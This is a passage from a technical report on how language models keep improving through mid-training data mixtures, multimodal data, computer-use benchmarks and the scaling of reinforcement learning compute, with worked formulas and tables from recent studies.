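Singhal and colleagues start from a finished base model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They train it on another 500 billion tokens:

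| Material | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed code changes, with their context | 40.8% | 205 billion |
| Whole software projects | 20.0% | 101 billion |
| Text from the original pretraining mix | 20.0% | 101 billion |
| Agent transcripts | 10.0% | 50 billion |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | 25 billion |
| Edits and file histories | 3.0% | 15 billion |
| Logs from building and running software | 1.2% | 6 billion |

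The team first selects the data. For the code changes, the model reads the surrounding code before predicting the change. The team keeps a whole project only if at least 20% of its code files import or are imported by another file, since a folder of unrelated scripts gives no practice in using code defined elsewhere. The team includes text from the original mix to stop the model forgetting what it knew. The choice of mixture involves trade-offs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a maths-heavy mixture raised a small model's score on the GSM8K word problems from 14% to 44% but helped less on most other tests, so the developers chose a mixture with more code.

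NVIDIA's model then trains on stretches of up to 256,000 tokens. Mid-training on short stretches can damage a model's ability to use long inputs. In *PRISM* (2026), Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues mid-trained an IBM model on 8,000-token stretches, and its score on a test of retrieving information from 128,000-token inputs fell from 59 to 6. The best repair they tried brought it back to 42. Labs lengthen the context at different stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of Llama 3.1 did it before mid-training, those of Qwen 3 afterwards, and those of GLM 4.5 only after fine-tuning.

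Much of the text in agent transcripts, such as error messages and search results, comes from tools. NVIDIA's model reads this text, but NVIDIA leaves it out of the loss so that the model practises choosing actions rather than imitating the tools' replies. The team also removes transcripts in which the agent found the solution in the project's history or on the internet.

The last choice is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. As in pretraining, many recipes lower it towards the end. Wang and colleagues kept it constant for 200 billion tokens, then reduced it to a tenth of that value over a final 20 billion. They also added more worked solutions during this final stage, and they think the falling rate strengthens the effect of the new data. Singhal and colleagues kept their rate constant, but used a lower one for a larger model to protect its general abilities.

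In an early 100-billion-token test of mid-training, agent transcripts made up a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the gain. After identical fine-tuning, the model without mid-training solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.5% for the model mid-trained without agent transcripts and 63.5% for the model mid-trained on the full mixture. The model without mid-training received no extra training in its place, so the test doesn't show whether using the same compute for RL would have achieved more.

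### Dividing a fixed budget

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied mid-training and RL in models of only 100 million weights. They trained the models entirely on synthetic arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. After pretraining on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, they split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both focused on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They then tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations.

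To make the split fair, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Mid-training takes the same six or so operations per weight and token as pretraining. Their RL takes ten: two to write the attempt, two to run a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, and six for the update. The equivalent cost is therefore

T = (10/6) × N × r × L

where N is the number of problems, r the attempts at each and L the tokens per attempt. With 102,400 problems, six attempts and 2,048 tokens, RL costs as much as 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training.

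With a single attempt per problem, models did best on problems with 11 to 14 operations when 80% of the budget went to mid-training, and on problems with 15 to 20 when 80% went to RL. On the longer problems, a combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. However, when Zhang and colleagues allowed 128 attempts per problem and raised the budget to at least 8.4 billion tokens, RL alone solved more of the hardest problems than any other split. In this small-scale setting, at least, mid-training made RL more efficient but did not add abilities that RL alone could never have reached.

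### Why RL worked on Qwen and not on Llama

Wang and colleagues gave the same RL training to two base language models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Qwen improved steadily, and its reasoning grew longer. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

They then mid-trained copies of Llama, each on 20 billion tokens of different material, and repeated the RL. A carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages made RL much more effective, while another collection of maths pages barely helped and did not stop the repetition. Adding long worked solutions improved results further but made RL unstable, so the team had to raise the permitted answer length in stages. With the full recipe of 220 billion tokens, Llama matched Qwen after RL. This shows that mid-training was enough to close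 the gap, but not that a difference in mid-training caused it, because Alibaba has not fully disclosed Qwen's training data.

Runwal and colleagues found the same pattern in more models. They mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion tokens each. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average score on six maths, coding and science benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Four base models received RL without mid-training, and their scores on the AIME mathematics competition mostly stayed near zero. Adding science data to mid-training raised science scores after RL by 17 to 28 points, whereas changing the mix of RL problems made a difference of less than 2 points.

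These gains probably overstate how much the models learned. Mistral-7B went from 2% to 71% on a set of competition problems after mid-training alone. It can hardly have learned that much mathematics from 27 billion tokens, so part of the gain presumably came from learning to write out its reasoning and present an answer properly. Stronger models had also written many of the worked solutions in the training data. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so it should expect smaller gains.

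### Reasoning data from the start

Labs could add worked solutions even earlier, during pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, tested this with models of 8 billion weights, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. Reasoning data made up 20% of the mix for every model but one, which had none. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the model pretrained on the broadest reasoning data averaged 56.7% across eight benchmarks, against 37.9% for the model pretrained without any. Even with twice as much fine-tuning data, the model pretrained without reasoning data still scored below the weakest of the others at the end of fine-tuning.

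Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for weak pretraining, but their comparison varies both when the models got reasoning data and how much they got. The models given reasoning data early were trained on 200 billion tokens of it in addition to the shared fine-tuning. The gap between the final models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is also surprisingly large. They scored 73% and 41%, while the two base models had been much closer on science and knowledge tests. The weaker model may have lost points for the format of its answers as well as their content.

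Adding reasoning data does not always help, because it takes the place of other text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a one-layer network on an artificial world of 64 objects and 8 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts within chains of reasoning. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone when the test required the network to chain facts it had seen only on their own. Longer chains generally called for a larger share of single facts, because each chain used up more of the training budget.

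### A single jump or a continuing gain

NVIDIA's 500-billion-token run supports both views. Singhal and colleagues took copies of the model at several points, gave each the same fine-tuning and tested them on three sets of software repairs:

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 55.8% | 32.0% |
| 100 billion | 64.1% | 57.4% | 34.9% |
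| 200 billion | 64.3% | 59.7% | 35.8% |
| 300 billion | 63.5% | 62.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 billion | 64.5% | 62.8% | 35.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, 3.4 of the 3.8 points came from the first 100 billion tokens. On the Multilingual version, the score rose steadily up to 300 billion, but the next 200 billion added only 0.8 points.

In other experiments, gains levelled off sooner. Runwal and colleagues saw the average maths score of a model with 3 billion weights rise from 26 to 40 after 10 billion tokens and to 42 after 16 billion. Doubling that 16 billion added almost nothing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes essentially no further improvement after about 30 billion tokens of long-context training.

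However, a plateau before RL can hide progress. Wang and colleagues saved copies of Llama after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The last two scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token copy scored better after it. Runwal and colleagues measured their plateau before RL, so they could have missed a similar gain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from a maths model with a billion weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Later copies improved faster during RL and scored higher after the same amount of it. In the paper's chess models, the speed of improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of training tokens, so each doubling of the data increased the speed by the same amount.

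Labs can also spend more compute without making a single run longer. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a model improved during a long mid-training run, then levelled off and eventually got worse. They got better results by training several copies with slightly different settings and averaging their weights. Results kept improving as they added copies, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. By their analysis, though, averaging N independent copies divides the copies' individual errors by N and does not reduce the error they share. Going from one copy to two removes half of the individual error, while going from ten to twenty removes only another 5% of the original amount. Averaging can therefore extend the gains from mid-training, but it can't sustain them for years.

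New kinds of data are a more promising source of continuing gains. Agent transcripts helped NVIDIA's model much more than another 100 billion tokens of ordinary code. Better data can also reduce the number of tokens needed. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) presents a mid-training method built around records of agents editing and testing code, which Singhal and colleagues note matched an earlier recipe with fewer than half the tokens. Public code is finite, and NVIDIA's run used most of its natural sources about once. Models can generate more transcripts, but the team limits them to 10–15% of the mixture because it fears that more would make later RL less effective.

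A lab can also do this without a stronger model to copy. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that first trained on self-generated solutions, using 16 different strategies, solved 48.1% of problems within 64 attempts after RL, compared with 44.2% for models that went straight to RL. A lab could repeat the process, using each RL-trained model to generate mid-training data for the next one. The gains could continue for as long as RL kept producing better solutions, but RL would be responsible for much of the improvement.

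On this evidence, each kind of data gives one large jump followed by smaller gains. Mid-training can keep improving models as long as labs find new, useful kinds of data, but nobody has shown that labs can keep finding them for years.

### What counts as a frozen base

Mid-training changes far more of a model's weights than RL does. In Runwal and colleagues' experiments, it altered more than 90% of them, while RL altered about 5%. Mid-training can also lower the loss without a new pretraining run. NVIDIA's model became better at predicting unseen code during mid-training, so a lab that measured loss on its own code after this stage would find that the base model had improved.

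Loss may still be a poor guide to what mid-training achieved. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA found that prediction scores did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to help them choose a recipe. Shen and colleagues, however, could predict their chess models' results after RL well from pretraining loss. The likely reason is that the chess models all learned from the same kind of data, whereas the NVIDIA team compared different mixtures. Loss is therefore least informative when a lab changes the training data, which is the main purpose of mid-training.

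This also makes it harder to judge how much RL can improve a fixed base model. Wang and colleagues' two versions of Llama came from the same pretraining run, but RL worked on only one of them. Someone who knew only about the shared pretraining might attribute the success to better RL, even though the RL method was much the same and the main difference was 220 billion tokens of extra next-token training. Isolating the effect of RL requires comparing models with the same mid-training as well as the same pretraining.

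## Images, audio, video and screens as training data

Mid-training keeps improving models only while labs find useful new kinds of data, and much of the data they have not yet used is images, audio and video. Training on these could make models more capable in three ways. It could let them do tasks that are impossible with text alone, such as operating a program by looking at the screen. It could supply more training data as text runs short. It could also make them better at text tasks, for example if seeing many maps improved their reasoning about written directions. The evidence is strongest for new tasks. The extra data is plentiful but only partly replaces text, and the gains on text tasks are small and mostly limited to spatial and scientific problems.

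### How pictures and sound become tokens

The first layer of a language model converts each text token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network works only with embeddings. A picture or a sound can enter the same network once it is converted into embeddings of the same length.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used codebooks to turn images and speech into tokens. For images, a separate network divides each picture into a grid of 1,024 cells, describes each cell in numbers, and replaces each description with the nearest of 8,192 standard ones. The model can then learn to predict the next of the picture's 1,024 tokens exactly as it predicts the next word. Speech becomes 50 tokens a second from a codebook of 2,000, so an hour of speech is 180,000 tokens, roughly 15 times as many as its transcript.

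Rounding to a codebook loses detail, so many newer models do without one. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each picture into 256 square patches and used a single layer to turn the pixels of each patch into an embedding. Without a codebook, there is no fixed list of possible patches, so the model cannot give each one a probability. Developers therefore often compute the loss only on the text, so the model learns to use pictures to predict words but does not learn to predict pictures.

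Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one network to predict text token by token and to predict pictures by gradually removing noise from scrambled versions of them. They treated video as a series of pictures, one for each second.

### Adding sight later or training on everything from the start

Developers usually add image input to a language model after pretraining by attaching an encoder, a separate network already trained on images. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into embeddings that the language model can use, and the developers then continue training on images and text together. A lab that has stopped pretraining can therefore still add a modality to its existing model.

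A native multimodal model instead learns from all its modalities from the start. It can still have a separate image encoder (late fusion), or it can feed image patches almost directly into the main network (early fusion). Shukor and colleagues trained 457 native models, with 0.3 to 4 billion active weights, and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Both designs reached about the same loss with the same compute, and early fusion did slightly better in small models. Late fusion also needed more weights to make the best use of a given amount of compute.

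In both designs, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the average loss by about 11%, almost the same rate as for the text-only model GPT-3. Adding images does not seem to change how quickly models improve with scale. Shukor and colleagues trained even their late-fusion models from scratch, so the study does not show that labs should abandon attached encoders. A lab that already has a strong text model would have to repeat its text pretraining to switch to a natively multimodal model.

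### Competition and synergy

Aghajanyan and colleagues were the first to fit a scaling law to mixtures of modalities. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data: text, code, images, speech, molecules written as strings of symbols, images with captions, and speech with transcripts. The gain from scale differed for each kind. In their fits, doubling the number of weights cut the part of the loss due to limited network size by 23% for code, 12% for text and 9% for images.

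They then trained models on pairs of these, half the tokens from each, and added an interaction to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] / 2 − C + A/Nᵃ + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)ᵇ

The bracket, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one modality. C is the largest reduction in loss that the pair can get from information the modalities share. The last two terms are the loss added by making the modalities compete for the same weights and training. Aghajanyan and colleagues call it competition when these terms add up to more than C, which makes the joint model worse than two separate ones, and synergy when C is larger and the joint model is better. The two are equal at the "competition barrier".

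Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint training lowers a small model's loss by C = 0.10 but also adds a penalty of 0.15. The joint model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the average loss of the separate models. If the penalty falls to 0.04 for a larger model trained on more data, the joint model's loss is 0.06 lower than the average.

For speech and text, the law predicted that the model needing the least compute to reach the barrier would have about 28 billion weights and train on 45 billion tokens. The team trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models. The prediction held well beyond the largest size used in the fit, 6.7 billion weights, but the team tested only one pair of modalities. The law also averages the loss over both modalities, so it does not show how much of the improvement was in text.

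Under the formula, the joint loss can never be more than C below the average of the separate losses, however large the model. The gain approaches this limit gradually as models grow. But the formula assumes the limit, and the experiments did not establish it. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies another weakness in several of the earlier studies, which added text-only data to images paired with text. This changed both the share of paired data and the total amount of data, so the effects of the two changes could not be separated.

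### Whether images improve work with text

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the oldest well-known comparison, with exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision. Vision raised the score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, from 157 to 163 out of 170, but the report concludes that it had relatively little effect on most exams. The bar exam score was 298 out of 400 in both cases, which the report attributes to the absence of images in that exam. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether seeing the diagrams in a question helps, and provides little evidence about whether learning from pictures improves work with text.

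Training matched models from scratch is a better test. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about as many tokens of other material. The model trained with plain video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model. Adding captioned images made predictions worse, which the team attributes to the captions, which are unlike normal prose, rather than to the pictures. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. The multimodal models also trained on about twice as many tokens, so they needed far more compute even where text ability held up.

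In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra compute is needed when image-and-text data is added to plain text, for models of up to 3 billion active weights. With 30 tokens of image-and-text data for every 100 of plain text, a model needed 16.9% more total compute to match the loss of a text-only model. But it needed about 10% less compute on plain text, so the image-and-text data partly substituted for plain text.

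Most of the same researchers then tested whether the pictures were responsible for the saving. In *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they trained pairs of models on the same material, but replaced every image patch with a meaningless blank for one model in each pair. The two models' losses on plain text were within 0.13% of each other, and their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were nearly equal. The saving in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from the words that accompany the pictures.

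The pictures did help with written problems about space. Across 15 benchmarks with no images in the questions, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with real pictures and 39.9% when trained with blank ones. The advantage was most consistent in locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. It was close to zero on average for geometry and everyday physics. The model trained with blank pictures gained about 5 points for each doubling of its training tokens, so real pictures helped slightly less on these problems than doubling the training data.

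It is unclear whether this advantage grows with scale. In their first study, Wu and colleagues found that it grew with model size on two spatial tasks. In their second, which used more tasks and a cleaner comparison, the advantage was 3.6 points at 128 million weights, about 1.2 points at 590 million and 874 million, and 4.4 points at 3 billion.

Pictures of documents may be more useful for text tasks than photographs, because they contain knowledge that the usual conversion to text loses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, continued training several existing models on a collection of scientific papers. One copy of each model read text extracted from the papers, while another learned to predict the next patch of the page images. After identical fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had these scores on tests given entirely in text:

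| Test | No added papers | Papers as text | Papers as page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |

Training on page images produced better results than training on extracted text on every test, with about 20 billion tokens instead of 80 billion. The same was true for the three other models, including two that had been built only for text. Most of Qwen 3.5's improvement in mathematics came from the content of the papers, whether it was presented as images or text. In the two text-only models, the extracted text slightly lowered the mathematics score, and only the page images raised it. Zhang and colleagues found that page images had no advantage for material that was mostly plain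 text and the largest advantage for material with many figures, equations and tables. Extraction software also garbles these parts most often, so better software might recover some of the difference without using images.

### How much data images, audio and video could supply

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the supply of usable public text is limited to about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 estimated that the internet also holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It assumed that future models would need only 22 tokens for each image or second of video, so the images and video together would provide roughly 400 trillion tokens.

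If a lab keeps the number of tokens per weight constant, the network grows in proportion to the data and compute grows with the square of the data, so a lab with twice the data can use four times the compute. The table shows how much compute images and video could add under different assumptions. The text stock of 500 trillion tokens is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web.

| Text stock (tokens) | Tokens per image or second of video | Growth in data | Growth in compute | Doublings of compute |
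|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion | 22 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.7 |
| 300 trillion | 22 | 2.3 times | 5.4 times | 2.4 |
| 500 trillion | 1,024 | 42 times | 1,760 times | 10.8 |

Epoch AI itself concluded that images and video could each contribute about as much as text and allow training runs ten times as large, or 3.3 doublings. At the historical growth rate of four to five times a year, 1.7 to 3.3 doublings would take nine to twenty months.

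The last row counts the same images at 1,024 tokens each, the rate used by an earlier model, Chameleon-34B. The higher count seems to allow about five years of growth, but the finer encoding mostly makes the model use compute on details such as the texture of a wall. A count of visual tokens therefore measures how much compute a lab could use, but not how much the model would learn.

Audio adds little training data. Epoch AI estimates the public supply at 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds, which would be 25 to 50 trillion tokens at Aghajanyan and colleagues' rate of 50 tokens a second. Labs can also transcribe speech into text, but people speak only two or three words a second, so all that audio would give at most about 3 trillion tokens of text. Transcripts of every video on the internet would come to only about 30 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text stock, even if somebody were talking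 throughout each one.

Visual data is also a poor substitute for text because models need so much of it to learn vision. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the best amount of visual data grew faster with compute than the best amount of text. They extrapolate that a model with a trillion weights would need 51 times as much visual data relative to text as a model with a billion. The difference in growth rates was smaller in networks that use only some of their weights for each token, as many large models do.

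Material that contains language or technical knowledge, such as scanned pages, diagrams and lectures, is probably the most useful part of this supply for a lab that mainly wants better reasoning and coding. None of these estimates gives the size of that part. Ordinary video is far more plentiful and seems to do little harm, but it did not replace text in any of these experiments.

### Operating a computer from screenshots

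Using a computer is the clearest case of a new modality making new tasks possible. The model receives a screenshot, returns an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives another screenshot. A text-only model can use only programs that accept written commands or have a text description of their on-screen buttons, while a model that reads screenshots can work with almost any program built for people.

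OSWorld is the best-known test of this ability. When researchers released it in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks. A revised version, OSWorld-Verified, appeared in July 2025 and fixed more than 300 faults. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* describes it as 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and puts the human score at 72.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 62.9%, according to the same site's *Computer use*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% using screenshots alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the best agent system had scored 90.2%.

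OSWorld 2.0 is harder, and its usual score gives partial credit. Among the early results in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%, both with a 150-step limit. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes (*GPT-6 Astra*).

Partial credit makes the models look more dependable than they are. An assistant that completes most of an expense claim but enters the wrong amount has not saved its user much work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, and it allowed 500 steps, so the result is not directly comparable with the others.

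Models could already read screenshots when OSWorld came out, so image input alone cannot explain the rise in scores from about 12% to 86%, even allowing for the repaired tasks. Image input made the tasks possible, but better base models and RL on computer tasks are more likely causes of the improvement.

### World models and robots

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often as video, and a robot can use those predictions to plan. Tong and colleagues tested this with recordings from moving robots. Their model takes four frames and a movement written as text, and predicts the next view. To plan a route, a program tries 120 sequences of movements, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and improves the sequences until the final view resembles a picture of the goal.

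General video improved planning more than extra robot data did. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of each planned more accurately than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot data. In a further test with 200 billion tokens in total, the model was competitive even when only 1% came from robots. This is encouraging for robotics, where recordings are scarce and expensive. But the tests measured errors in short planned paths, not whether a robot could do useful work. They also don't show that learning to predict movement makes a model better at mathematics or programming.

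### A steady rise or a wider range

The best argument that modalities add steadily to general capability is that their benefits may appear only at scale. The controlled experiments from 2026 used models with at most a few billion active weights, far fewer than the 30 billion at which speech and text began to help each other. Wu and colleagues also found that pictures became more useful as compute increased. Removing them raised the loss on the accompanying text by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and by 8.1% at a budget about 24 times larger, the largest tested. But this measures how well a model uses a picture to predict the words beside it, which can improve a lot without any improvement on text alone. In the same experiment, the loss on plain text did not change.

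Training on text also seems to help with images more than the reverse. Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual training consistently improved the images a model produced, while adding visual data made little difference to its text. If this holds at larger scales, a lab that improves its text training will also get better vision, but adding visual data will do little for text.

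The apparent size of the gain depends partly on how it is measured. An index that combines many benchmarks will rise if its makers add tests of screen use and models learn to pass them, even if those models are no better at anything they could already do. The wider range of abilities is still valuable, because a model that can use ordinary office software can do jobs that a better reasoner without vision cannot. Each new kind of task also gives RL something else to train on.

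New modalities are therefore more likely to produce a few large jumps in what models can do than years of steady improvement. A lab with a frozen base model could still make such a jump by attaching an encoder, or by continuing to train on page images as Zhang and colleagues did. But frontier models already handle text, pictures and screens, so the most obvious jumps have already happened.

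## Reinforcement learning: how gains grow with compute

In 2024, labs spent only a small part of their training compute on RL. By early 2026, at least one company had spent more compute on post-training a model than had gone into pretraining it. A lab with a frozen base model could keep doing RL, which requires only the model, a supply of tasks and a way to score attempts. How much the model would improve depends on the gain from each further increase in compute and on whether the lab can find enough good tasks.

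### One training step

Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026), that open-source developers have largely converged on a simple method known as GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Take again a model that gets three of eight attempts at a mathematics problem right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's average is 0.375. The advantage of each attempt is its score minus this average:

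right answer: 1 − 0.375 = +0.625

wrong answer: 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.484, to get +1.29 and −0.77. The update then moves the probability of every token in an attempt up or down in proportion to that attempt's advantage. A right answer gets a larger advantage on a harder problem. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage before the division would have been 0.875.

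Suppose the model began four of the attempts by factorising and four by expanding, and all three right answers came from factorising. Before the division, the advantages of the factorising attempts add up to +1.5 and those of the expanding attempts to −1.5. Depending on the learning rate, the update might raise the model's chance of factorising from 50% to 55%. One factorising attempt failed because of a later slip, and the update also penalises its sensible first step. Such errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many problems, but they slow learning.

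Real runs use much larger batches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. In large runs, some chips often write attempts while others update the weights, so the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, the training program multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30 gets a ratio of 1.5. The program also limits the ratio so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update.

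### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early stages, as labs already do for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on the study, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws used for pretraining:

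R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 4,000 GPU-hours for M and 1 for B, the formula gives:

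| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% |
| 64,000 | 57.6% |
| 256,000 | 59.4% |

The first two fourfold increases in compute add 12 points each, the next adds less than 6 and the last less than 2.

Khatri and colleagues compared common training choices by whether they changed the ceiling or only how fast a run approached it. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the weights round numbers slightly differently, which distorts the probability ratios. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing how the update limits the ratios also raised it. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-weight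 model using a sixth as much RL compute. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers and how to rescale the advantages, mainly affected speed.

This division is not strict. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs had about the same ceiling, including the one without the more precise arithmetic. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore only add speed or stability to a good one.

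In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. But these curves extrapolate by a factor of two or three, while forecasts for the next few years must extrapolate by a factor of a hundred or more.

The ceiling also applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe, so it is not a general limit on RL. A better base model can help too. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

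### How well short runs reveal the ceiling

The first three rows of the table rise in steps of 12 points. A straight line fitted to only those rows would give 64% at 64,000 GPU-hours, which is above the ceiling. Shen and colleagues object to the S-curve for this reason, arguing that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to flatten. For their own chess models they used a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points.

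Cheng and colleagues tested both curves on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, then continued the runs to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Which curve predicted better depended on the training data, even over less than a doubling of compute, so neither is a safe basis for a forecast to 2030.

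The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten on a fixed set of problems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in two video games by using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. They had different versions of the playing program attempt the same game levels and counted the version with the higher score as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a version trained with ten times as much compute as another would win 78–80% of their comparisons. The Elo ratings were predictable for up to 100 times more compute, but the average game score was not.

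Zheng and colleagues trained small game-playing networks rather than language models, and they doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. In one game, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. Still, their result suggests that part of the flattening in language-model studies comes from the test. The test can't explain all of the flattening, because ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, well short of a perfect score.

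### RL's share of training compute

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) gathers estimates for the first reasoning models, which learned through RL to work through problems at length before answering. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed very little RL, but both had already trained on worked solutions from stronger reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues give a figure for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* relies on a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 for that model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* gives the figure for Composer 1.5, a coding model.

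| Model | RL compute as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (by February 2026) | over 100%, including other post-training |

These figures use different units. R1-Zero's share is in GPU-hours, but chips do fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5–20% of their top speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. On that assumption, R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours amount to about 0.6–2.4% of the operations used to pretrain its base model. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 20% for R1, R1-Zero's sister model, now looks too high.

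Composer 1.5 is the clearest case of increasing RL without changing the pretrained model. Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for Composer 1, and scores on the company's internal coding test kept rising. However, Cursor gives no absolute figures, and RL compute can exceed pretraining compute more easily at a company that starts from a modest base model than at a frontier lab. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably did not yet use quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were close.

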